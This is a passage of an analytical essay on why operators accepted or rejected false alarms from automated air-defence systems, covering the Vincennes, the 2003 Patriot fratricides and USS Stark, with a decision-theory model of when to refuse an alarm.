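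Two of Carlson's operators on Sides were more definite, concluding that it was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. One remembered reporting this to the officer running the command center, who did not remember hearing it. By 10:23 people in the command center were shouting about a commercial aircraft. None of this reached Rogers. A few minutes earlier, the squadron commander had placed Sides under Rogers's tactical command, so by objecting, Carlson would have been contradicting the officer now directing his ship.

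### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias does not explain the adviser's mistake, because he ignored the automation. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. The recorders also show that no aircraft set off the ship's programmed Aegis alerts during the engagement, although the system did mark the airliner as tactically significant.

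Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgment. The system supplied an altitude, a speed and a Mode 3 code. These were consistent with an airliner, but a military aircraft could also send a Mode 3 code and climb. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) claims that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this, but Aegis made no identification for them to reject. The crew misread some of its measurements and ignored others.

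Automation bias better describes how the F-14 label arose. The identification supervisor accepted one brief reading from a panel without establishing that it belonged to the aircraft he was watching. If Cox is right, deference to Aegis also kept Carlson silent. Fogarty lists confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for agreeing to the shot. Less and Carlson could not see Vincennes's consoles and trusted them too much, while the adviser, who could see one, listened to his colleagues instead.

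The design made these mistakes easier to commit and harder to notice. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended making the large screens able to show altitude and having the panel's listening distance follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The firing procedure did not prevent the mistake either, because none of its steps required anyone to check the airliner's altitude. It did require several people to act before a missile could launch, which ensured that they agreed to fire. Between 10:22 and 10:24, one operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar for the missiles more than twenty times. The system would not assign one because the officer coordinating air defense kept pressing the wrong buttons and had not completed the authorization.

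## How did Patriot crews come to shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times Patriot's software reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and soldiers believed the report. The crew of the Vincennes had made nearly the opposite mistake, getting an aircraft's altitude wrong when their computers had it right.

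The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute in which it could have held fire. Commanders then added a step to give themselves a second look at any target. Eleven days after the first shootdown, taking that step fired the missiles that hit the F/A-18.

### What each mode leaves to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director oversees their engagements. The computer finds and classifies objects in both firing modes, which differ only in the crew's role. In one, the crew must approve each shot, and in the other, the system fires unless the crew stops it. A separate setting makes identification automatic or manual, so an operator may decide whether to fire after the computer has already identified the target.

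When Patriot entered service in 1984, according to Hawley, Army guidance told units to avoid its automatic mode because the algorithms were "brittle", meaning they handled clear cases well but ambiguous ones unreliably. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds, which gave them too little time to approve each step. Afterwards Hawley heard stories of near misses on friendly aircraft, but the Army heard mostly about success and went on to cut its crews' experience and training.

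In 2003 commanders also wanted to intercept missiles early. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, describes the Iraqi missiles as fairly slow. But their range was short, and the coalition wanted to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads, which meant launching earlier and left crews less time to think. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The committee counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as successes. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, so there was a good case for automating missile interception.

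Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its crews could fire at ballistic missiles and, in self-defense, at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Crews therefore had to tell airplanes from missiles, but not friendly airplanes from Iraqi ones, which is the usual problem in air defense. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on how well the weapon suited its operators, found that Patriot's users believed the system would not confuse airplanes with missiles. A series of operational tests had already shown that it sometimes confused them.

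### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The crew fired, and the missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry.

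The symbol appeared because the aircraft's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered the many such missiles available around the world, and the Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. They also included the absence of an IFF reply, so an operator who saw the missile symbol and then took the aircraft's silence as confirmation may have been counting the same fact twice.

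The Tornado did not identify itself because its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. Groundcrew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft had reported no problem. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. The navigator checked his switches, but some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for returning with a failed IFF but no reason to use them.

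The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 still worked. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

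The pilot followed the published heights and speeds for returning to the base. The Board noted that he might have flown a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

### The minute in which the crew could have waited

The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that ZG710 "would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed" if they had delayed. On this view, the crew could probably have avoided the shootdown by waiting, even without working out that the symbol was wrong. The Pentagon duty officer of October 1979 similarly let a predicted impact time pass before raising the alarm.

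But that officer was in Washington and the predicted impact was in the sea off Oregon. The Patriot crew thought the missile was aimed at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. They had no particular reason to expect the label to change. The training they had completed taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The Board's judgment about the delay is believable, but the crew could not easily have made it at the time. The Board also qualified that judgment with "probably", and the ministry did not estimate how many seconds of delay would have been enough.

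It is unclear what a delay would have involved, because the published findings do not settle which mode the battery was in. The ministry describes a crew that decided to fire and launched, which makes semi-automatic mode somewhat more likely. Hawley, however, attributes both shootdowns to the switch to automatic mode and describes the units as remaining in it after the first. In semi-automatic mode, the crew could have spared the Tornado by doing nothing, whereas in automatic mode they would have had to stop the engagement.

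In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, inferred from the British findings that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the evidence of what the operators saw, and of whether they properly queried the Tornado at all, comes from the operators. The inference is reasonable, since the Board had the aircraft's own recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, but the ministry mentions no recording from the battery.

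Postol also compared speeds. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the theater was the American HARM, which flies at roughly 2,000 feet per second, and he put the Tornado at a little over 800. At those speeds, a HARM one minute away would be more than 20 miles off and a Tornado about nine. He estimated that the Tornado was 10 to 15 miles away. He also read the findings as saying that the crew fired at once, which goes further than the ministry did. His main objection, which does not depend on those details, was that an airliner-like speed should have counted heavily against the missile label. Either the software gave speed too little weight, he argued, or its criteria were loose enough to include missiles much slower than any Iraq was likely to fire.

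The two governments published their conclusions on the same day but emphasised different things. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) also reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. His ministry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot, its rules or its crews.

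### A missile fired at a Patriot

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss by local time, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He mistook the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, for part of an Iraqi air-defense site and fired a missile at it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. FlightGlobal (2004) also reports that the Patriot radar had targeted the aircraft, so the warning was apparently accurate.

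The incident suggests it was not absurd for the soldiers who shot down the Tornado to fear an incoming missile, since a Patriot battery came under missile attack from its own side that week.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, was there when the F-16's missile struck, and the soldiers around him thought it was Iraqi mortar fire. His account in The Register also describes operators struggling with false ballistic missiles on their screens, some of which were American aircraft and others nothing. Sometimes the system corrected itself. Once, everyone in a command post was staring at the screens when a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

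Riggs does not explain what the man knew. If he was right, the correct refusal came from a contractor who presumably understood the equipment better than the soldiers did, and who had to run into the room to deliver it.

### The second look that fired the missiles

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a check on the automatic mode without giving up its speed. Hawley describes their solution, which was to leave the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It worked like this:

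1. The computer classifies a track as a ballistic missile and selects it for engagement.
2. No launcher is ready, so nothing fires.
3. Someone looks at the track and, if satisfied that it is real, brings a launcher to ready.
4. The system is still in automatic mode and still has a target, so the first available launcher fires.

Step 3 had become the decision to fire, although its name still sounded like preparation. On most weapons, making ready and firing are separate acts, and a soldier can make the weapon ready before deciding whether to fire.

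On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, past Karbala, where Patriots were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each report made the soldiers at all three posts more confident that the other reports were correct.

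Two batteries watching the same sky with the same kind of radar, and presumably much the same software, provide only weak confirmation of each other's readings. The second look generally had this weakness because it gave people more time with the evidence that had produced the error without requiring them to find any other kind. In 1979 and 1980, the American officers who dismissed false nuclear warnings could check whether satellites and radars agreed. The soldiers near Karbala had agreement from only one kind of sensor.

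The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two interceptors launched at once.

In other accounts, someone chose to fire. The Post reported that the command post ordered two missiles launched, and Brookings described an operator approving the system's recommendation. Central Command's statement, quoted by NBC News, is closer to Hawley's account. It said the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two interceptors launched, and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process". Hawley also describes an order about status, which a newspaper could easily have shortened to an order to launch. His version is probably right, although Central Command did not explain which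 procedures were violated.

A clearer procedure might not have saved White. According to Central Command's summary, the staff believed they "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. If the tactical director shared that belief, he might have deliberately ordered a launch a few seconds later. The confusion over "ready" took away his chance to decide, and nobody can know what he would have decided.

### What the crews saw, and why nobody aborted

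Accounts also disagree about what the screens showed. Central Command said that the batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote the same in 2007, but in 2017 he said that the track was false and that investigators had traced it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. By that account, the interceptor flew to the part of the sky where the computer had placed the false track, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, and picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

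The difference matters for judging the crew, because a transponder query might have exposed the error only if the track was the aircraft itself. An artifact has no transponder, so it would have given no reply, just like a real ballistic missile. The later version explains how a jet in steady flight could produce a track that looked like a ballistic missile, which Central Command's summary does not. But the full investigations are classified, so readers cannot check Hawley's account against them.

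A Patriot operator can destroy an interceptor in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director should have done this to end the engagement, and it recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation apparently went no further.

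Hawley's argument is stronger, mainly because there was so little time. White radioed that he could see two missiles launch, and they hit him less than ten seconds later, according to what Navy officials told his father. In that time, someone at the command post would have had to realise that the launchers had fired without his intending it, and then that the target was not a missile, though three posts had just agreed that it was. Nothing reported so far suggests that what the screens showed changed in between. If he was unsure of the target, he would also have had to weigh the risk of letting a real warhead through. The board said the evidence for stopping was available, and perhaps it was, but a person with ten seconds and no new information could make very little use of the ability to abort.

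After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile usually arrives before a crew can get that approval. The new rule protected aircraft by largely disabling Patriot, and the coalition was fortunate that Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

### What the Defense Science Board blamed

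From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board reviewed the incidents and found three shortfalls, but it acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

The first problem was that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already shown this, and the committee was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. The second was situational awareness, or how much each unit knew about what else was in the air. The committee thought the armed forces were a long way from routinely sharing and matching tracks among Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships, though people tended to assume they already did. A battery could be "very much alone", and its closest connection, the link to its battalion, was sometimes weak.

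The third shortfall was in Patriot itself. Its operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The committee wanted operators to have more control.

It did not rank the three, though their order and the space it gave to the first two have encouraged some readers to treat the software as secondary. It gave the F-16 incident only one sentence. That case involved no Patriot decision to fire, so a fuller account might have helped separate the general identification problem from the one specific to Patriot.

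### A warning from 1992

Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. In 1992, while working on an Army project about automated command, he had read the research on how people supervise machines and concluded that the Army would have trouble if it kept using the automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who designed Patriot and its training, and made the same case in an unpublished paper. After the war he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened".

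Hawley's warning deserves some weight, but less than it seems to. He published a version of the paper only in 2005, when everybody knew what had gone wrong, and the claim that it was accurate is his own. By his own estimate, specialists are good at predicting the kinds of error a badly designed system will produce but poor at predicting when or how often they will occur. A warning of that kind would eventually have proved right in almost any long war.

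His diagnosis has better support than his prophecy, because the Army's own investigators reached much of it separately. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the classified inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the shootdowns back through a series of decisions, most of which predated the war by years:

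- Designers automated what they could and left the operators whatever remained, without working out what that was or whether people could do it.
- Operational tests revealed that the software misclassified tracks, but the knowledge did not reach operator training or battle procedures.
- Training emphasised routines. The inquiries criticised "rote drills", and the Army's board called the system too lethal for crews trained to so low a standard.
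- Personnel practice put inexperienced soldiers at the consoles in the batteries and the battalion command post.

He resisted blaming the operators, who had done what their training and their commanders encouraged. Two of the eleven American engagements (18 percent) were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and he attributed this to the habits of the whole organisation.

Boredom matters in this account because automatic mode changes the crew's job from doing a task to monitoring it. Someone who does a task hour after hour knows roughly what is going on, but someone watching a machine do it has to work that out in the minute when it fails. People are also bad at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. Vane's minute of panic was the crew trying to understand the situation. Hawley therefore doubts that training alone would be enough, although he wants much more of it. He calls reliable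 supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

This is a problem for the Pentagon's long-standing requirement for "positive human control". Hawley reports that the requirement had applied to air-defense systems for roughly twenty years, with little effect on how anyone built or used them. Officials interpreted it so loosely that every Patriot unit in Iraq would have met it. Yet on 2 April the tactical director thought he was still preparing to decide whether to fire, when his order had already settled the matter.

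### Was it really the identification equipment?

There is a good case that trust in software was a side issue. The British Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have kept Patriot from labeling the aircraft a missile and the crew from firing, and two of the Defense Science Board's three shortfalls concern equipment outside Patriot's software. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, McCarthy (2013) notes that the battery relied for identification only on Mode 4, which failed. On this view, better transponders and radios would have saved the aircraft however much the crews trusted the software.

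One way to test this is to ask what each remedy alone would have done. The answers are judgments, and the evidence for the F/A-18 is thinner.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working IFF reply | Would have prevented the shot, according to the Ministry of Defence | Doubtful, and useless if the track was an artifact |
| Better data links | Would probably have helped | The posts were already sharing reports, which spread the error; links to other kinds of sensor might have helped |
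| Tighter software criteria | Would probably have helped | Unclear, because the cause of the false track is in dispute |
| A crew slower to believe the label | Probably enough | Possible, if anyone had looked for other evidence |

The objection therefore fits the Tornado shootdown well but the F/A-18 shootdown poorly. Central Command's explanation, as the Washington Post and NBC News reported it, did not mention an IFF failure on White's aircraft. The battery crews could also talk to their command post, and doing so made things worse.

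Even for the Tornado, the dead transponder became fatal only because the software and the crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. Mode 4 was known to be unreliable, so a missing reply should have meant very little. The crew also had to tell an airplane from a missile, which a radar can attempt from speed and path without any reply. IFF was a backup for that classification, which should not have been so easy to get wrong. Fixing IFF was still the cheapest remedy, and starting with the transponders would have been the right way to protect other Tornados quickly.

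A broken transponder explains why the crew needed to refuse to fire, but only partly why they did not refuse, because armed forces keep a person at the console largely for occasions when the equipment fails. The crew was cut off from headquarters and had little to go on except the symbol and whatever they knew about how often such symbols were wrong. The Army had test results on that question but had not passed them on.

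## When should an operator disbelieve an alarm?

An operator should disbelieve an alarm when acting on it would, on average, do more harm than ignoring it. That depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, and on how bad it would be to act on a false alarm or ignore a true one. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little idea how likely an alarm was to be true, but figures from that war allow a rough estimate.

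### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

In the 2003 Iraq campaign, American Patriot crews engaged 11 targets: nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Over about the same month, coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003). That count excludes helicopters.

1. Two mistakes in 41,404 sorties is one in 20,702, or about 1 in 20,000.
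2. Patriot therefore spared a friendly flight more than 99.99 percent of the time.
3. But crews engaged only nine real missiles, so the two mistakes were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

The 1 in 20,000 figure is the risk to a pilot on a given flight. An operator about to fire should care more about the 18 percent of engagements that were mistakes. That share is so high because real missiles were rare. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by about 4,600 to one. If crews had engaged 900 real missiles and made the same two mistakes, only one engagement in 451 would have been wrong. To bring mistakes down to one engagement in 100 in the actual war, the error rate would have had to fall to about one in 455,000 friendly flights, 22 times lower than it was.

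Counting one chance of error per sortie is a simplification, because many flights went nowhere near a Patriot while others passed several batteries that could each have misread them. The Defense Science Board counted 60 Patriot units and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", which would make the error rate per observation about one in a million. With only two events, a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000 sorties would fit the record. These uncertainties about the rate per sortie don't change the 2 in 11.

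The 11 targets do not include every alarm. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said that crews did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Crews also saw false missiles that they did not fire at, and nobody has published a count of those. The 9 in 11 is therefore the share of real threats among the targets that had passed every existing check. It is suitable for judging one more check just before launch, but poor for judging everything the crews did.

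### Anti-radiation missiles alone

The 11 engagements also include two kinds of alarm. Crews engaged ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real, and one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado.

The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) states that nobody fired anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. This is probably true of Iraq but probably false overall, because an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar the day after the Tornado was lost, most likely with that kind of weapon. The newspaper gives no source, but Central Command's list of Iraqi launches, as Boese reported it that April, contains ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile. Postol also thought that the only anti-radiation missile in the theater was American.

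If so, every alarm about an Iraqi anti-radiation missile in that war was false. The battery could not yet know this when the Tornado's crew died on the third day of the air strikes. But its commanders knew something about what weapons Iraq owned and whether Iraq's air force was flying, and aircraft usually launch these missiles. A battery crew told to expect perhaps one real anti-radiation missile in 20 such alarms, or one in 100, would have had a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

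### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from firing wrongly, and M the loss from failing to fire at a real threat.

- Firing does harm only if the threat is not real, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F.
- Refusing does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected loss is pM.

Refusing is better when pM is less than (1 − p)F. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(F + M) < F, so the operator should refuse when

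**p < F/(F + M)**

| How the losses compare | Refuse if p is below |
|---|---|
| Firing wrongly is ten times worse | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Failing to fire is ten times worse | 9% |
| Failing to fire is a hundred times worse | 1% |

A low threshold for sounding an alarm can be right even if it produces many false alarms. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War and attributes most of them to satellites misreading other sources of heat. One night, 250 members of an Army hospital spent two hours in the dark in chemical suits and later learned that radar had mistaken returning American bombers for Scuds. That was unpleasant, but a real chemical attack on people without masks would have been far worse. The commanders were therefore right to sound the alarm on weak evidence, though the same evidence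 would not have justified shooting at the bombers.

F also depends on what is in the sky when the alarm is false. In the first week of that war, Patriot's computers reacted to stray radio signals, and batteries wasted 22 or 24 missiles firing at nothing. In 2003, if Hawley's later account is right, an interceptor fired at a false track hit an F/A-18 instead, so F can be large in a crowded sky even when the target doesn't exist.

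### What a veto is worth

Now suppose a person can refuse to act on the alarm, and does so with probability c when it is false and w when it is true.

- A system that always fires has an expected loss of (1 − p)F.
- With the veto, false alarms get through less often but some real threats do too. The loss becomes (1 − p)(1 − c)F + pwM.

Subtracting the second loss from the first gives the value of the veto:

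**(1 − p)cF − pwM**

With p = 9/11 and equal losses, this is positive only if 2c > 9w, or c > 4.5w. In 11 engagements like those of 2003, an operator who refused half of false alarms and 5 percent of true ones would, on average, save one aircraft and let 0.45 missiles through, a net gain. If the operator refused 20 percent of true alarms instead, 1.8 missiles would get through, and the army would do better without the veto. Caution alone is not enough, because refusing more alarms of every kind raises w along with c.

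Before the operator looks further, the odds are 9 to 2 that the target is a missile. If the operator then notices something 4.5 times as common among aircraft as among missiles, such as a low speed, the odds become even. Stronger evidence makes refusing to fire the better choice if shooting down an aircraft would be as bad as letting a missile through, provided the software has not already used the same clue.

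For supposed ballistic missiles alone, nine in ten were real, so c would have to exceed nine times w to justify holding fire. On those odds, with equal losses and no other evidence, the soldiers who mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile would have been right to fire. They wrongly accepted the alarm, but someone with better judgment and the same screen might have done so too.

For supposed anti-radiation missiles, where the probability p that an alarm was real was close to zero, almost any refusal would have been better than always firing. But always firing is a poor baseline when p is that low. If p is 1 in 20 and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the expected loss per alarm is 0.95 for always firing, about half that for an operator who catches half the false alarms, and 0.05 for never firing. In such a case, it is better to remove the system's authority to fire, or tighten its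 criteria, than to rely on an operator's veto.

### A missile warning when the forces would survive

For a nuclear warning, M is easy to overestimate. Launching does not stop incoming warheads, so a country suffers the damage they do either way. M is only what it loses by retaliating later instead of at once, which is fairly little if submarines and enough land-based missiles would survive a first strike. F is the loss from a nuclear war started by mistake.

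If starting a nuclear war by mistake (F) is 1,000 times worse than retaliating late (M), leaders should launch only when the probability that an attack is real (p) is above 99.9 percent. In 1960 the radar in Greenland reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty when the moon rose, but that figure was the computer's rating of its own reading, not p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and that a convincing false alarm comes once a decade. A century would then bring one real attack and ten false alarms on average, so p is about 9 percent when an alarm sounds. At that p, launching on the alarm alone makes sense only if retaliating late is more than ten times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

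The best argument against waiting is that a country that could lose nearly all its missiles on the ground might be unable to retaliate, and an enemy who knew it would wait might be more willing to attack. In that case, the policy of waiting raises p, which the formula treats as fixed. This objection is serious for a country with a small, exposed arsenal but much weaker if the missiles would survive, and it doesn't make a particular alarm more reliable. According to Podvig's reconstruction, Soviet planners meant to wait for nuclear explosions.

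### USS Stark and the cost of holding back

Waiting proved deadly for the frigate USS Stark. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Iraq was then practically an American ally, and the attack was a mistake.

According to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018), the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer in charge of the combat information center at about 20:15 to keep a close eye on the aircraft. At 21:03, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked that officer for permission to send the standard radio warning, and he answered, "No, wait." At 21:05 the aircraft turned toward the ship, and nobody noticed. It fired the first missile at 21:07. The crew sent two radio warnings at 21:08, and the missile hit a minute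 later.

Nobody aboard had proposed firing, so this was not strictly a veto. The officers expected the aircraft to fly past, and they had reasons. A 1988 U.S. Naval Institute article counts 330 such Iraqi missions in the nine months before this one, which struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. If this was the 331st mission, the chance of an attack on an American ship, based on that record, was about 0.3 percent.

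If only lives count, and the choice was between killing one friendly pilot and losing 37 sailors, shooting was justified once the probability of an attack exceeded 1/38, or 2.6 percent. On the record alone, the officers were right not to shoot when the aircraft was 43 miles away. The odds changed when it turned toward the ship and locked its radar on, but by then the crew had only a few minutes.

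Unlike firing, sending a radio warning or preparing weapons does almost no harm if the aircraft is harmless, so even a very small chance of attack justifies doing both. Three days before the attack on USS Stark, an aircraft approached the destroyer USS Coontz in a similar way. At 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear and put a missile on the launcher. That pilot never turned toward the ship. The U.S. Navy report also records that a briefing had warned Stark's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The officers therefore had little reason to withhold a warning, even though they had good reason not to fire.

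The crew had also dealt with some alarms in advance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the sailor who monitored enemy radar signals had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because it went off too easily and distracted him. Switching an alarm off means refusing every false alarm and every true one, so c and w are both 100 percent. Brindel told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, that the ship normally kept its last-ditch gun, Phalanx, out of automatic mode because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. That was reasonable on a quiet day, but someone had to reverse it in time, and the gun was still on standby when the missiles arrived.

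Officials and the captain, Brindel, disagreed about whether the crew could have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have prevented the first hit. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel blamed the equipment, although he had told reporters days after the attack that the defenses were fully operational. The sensors may well have missed the missiles. But the radar did follow the aircraft, so faulty equipment does not explain why nobody noticed its turn or why the first radio warning went out five minutes late.

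Afterward President Reagan warned that American ships would fire on planes at a hint of hostile intent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ship Deaths at 28; Iraq, Iran Warned* reports. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement that clarified their authority to act against hostile intent, according to a later U.S. Naval Institute article. The rules in force that night already included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," so the revision probably changed how heavily captains weighed M more than what they were allowed to do.

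Less than fourteen months later, USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. With Stark's 37 deaths as M, the threshold for shooting at a two-man F-14 is 2/39, or 5 percent. For an airliner with 290 people aboard, it is 290/327, or 89 percent. A captain who thought an attack was 50 percent likely should therefore have fired at an F-14 but not at the airliner. Mislabeling the airliner as an F-14 made an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem less deadly.

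### Less time, fewer correct refusals

Operators usually need time to gather evidence before they can reject a false alarm. They may have to repeat an IFF query, phone another unit or watch whether a track behaves like a missile. Accepting the alarm requires only the symbol already on the screen, so a shorter deadline mostly lowers c, the operator's threshold for treating an alarm as real.

An operator who refused 5 percent of true alarms in the 11 engagements would let through an average of 0.45 missiles. The veto would then do more good than harm only if the operator caught more than 22.5 percent of false alarms. With a few minutes to decide, the operator might catch 60 percent of them and save 1.2 aircraft. With ten seconds, the operator might catch 10 percent and save only 0.2. These percentages are invented, but they show how a shorter deadline alone can make a useful veto harmful.

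If the operator runs out of time, the firing mode determines whether the system shoots. An army should therefore choose the mode based on which kind of target is more common that day, and it may need different modes for different kinds of alarm.

According to the Arms Control Association, a report on the 2003 Iraq war found that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles. The report recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of the batteries. Senior officers might judge better, but they could not collect much more evidence in 90 seconds than a lieutenant could. They could use the hours beforehand to work out how far to believe each kind of alarm, given the day's flights and what aircraft and missiles the enemy had. Extra time does little good if the crew doesn't use it, as happened on the Stark in the six minutes after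 "No, wait."

### Where the formulas fail

The biggest practical problem is that operators rarely know p, and experience can teach them the wrong value. In the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia, Patriot began reacting to false targets on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real missile attack there. On the 18th, one battery was credited with the first successful interception of a Scud, according to the Department of Defense. The interception seemed to have worked because no missile had landed, and most reports did not correct the mistake until after the war. A crew judging by these results would have concluded that its alarms were reliable when all of them so far had been false.

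Exercises could supply better numbers. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002. We can't calculate a rate from these reports without the number of flights and real targets in each exercise. An exercise with many simulated missiles and few friendly aircraft would also make the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a war like the one in 2003.

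Even an accurate count of past flights may mislead an operator if it covers the wrong cases. Stark's officers had hundreds of uneventful flights to reason from, but almost no cases of an aircraft turning toward an American ship and locking its radar onto it, so they had little basis for judging how often that meant harm. If they had seen the turn, they could have treated it as a reason to stop relying on the old average.

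The losses are in dispute too. Fear of chemical warheads made M large in 2003, but the missiles turned out to do no harm. It is also unclear how to weigh an airman's life against a soldier's, or either against a foreign passenger's. An operator who thinks the missile is coming at his own battery will probably put M higher than the pilot overhead would. Besides the aircraft, F includes the protection troops lost when the Air Force restricted Patriot after the second shootdown.

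A commander can set the rule before the shift begins, without exact figures, if the plausible values of p all fall above or all fall below the plausible thresholds. That was probably possible for anti-radiation missile alarms in 2003, and it is possible for a lone satellite warning when a country's retaliatory forces would survive an attack. If the ranges overlap, the decision depends on what evidence the operator can collect before the deadline, which may be none.

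## Why do people accept a wrong alarm?

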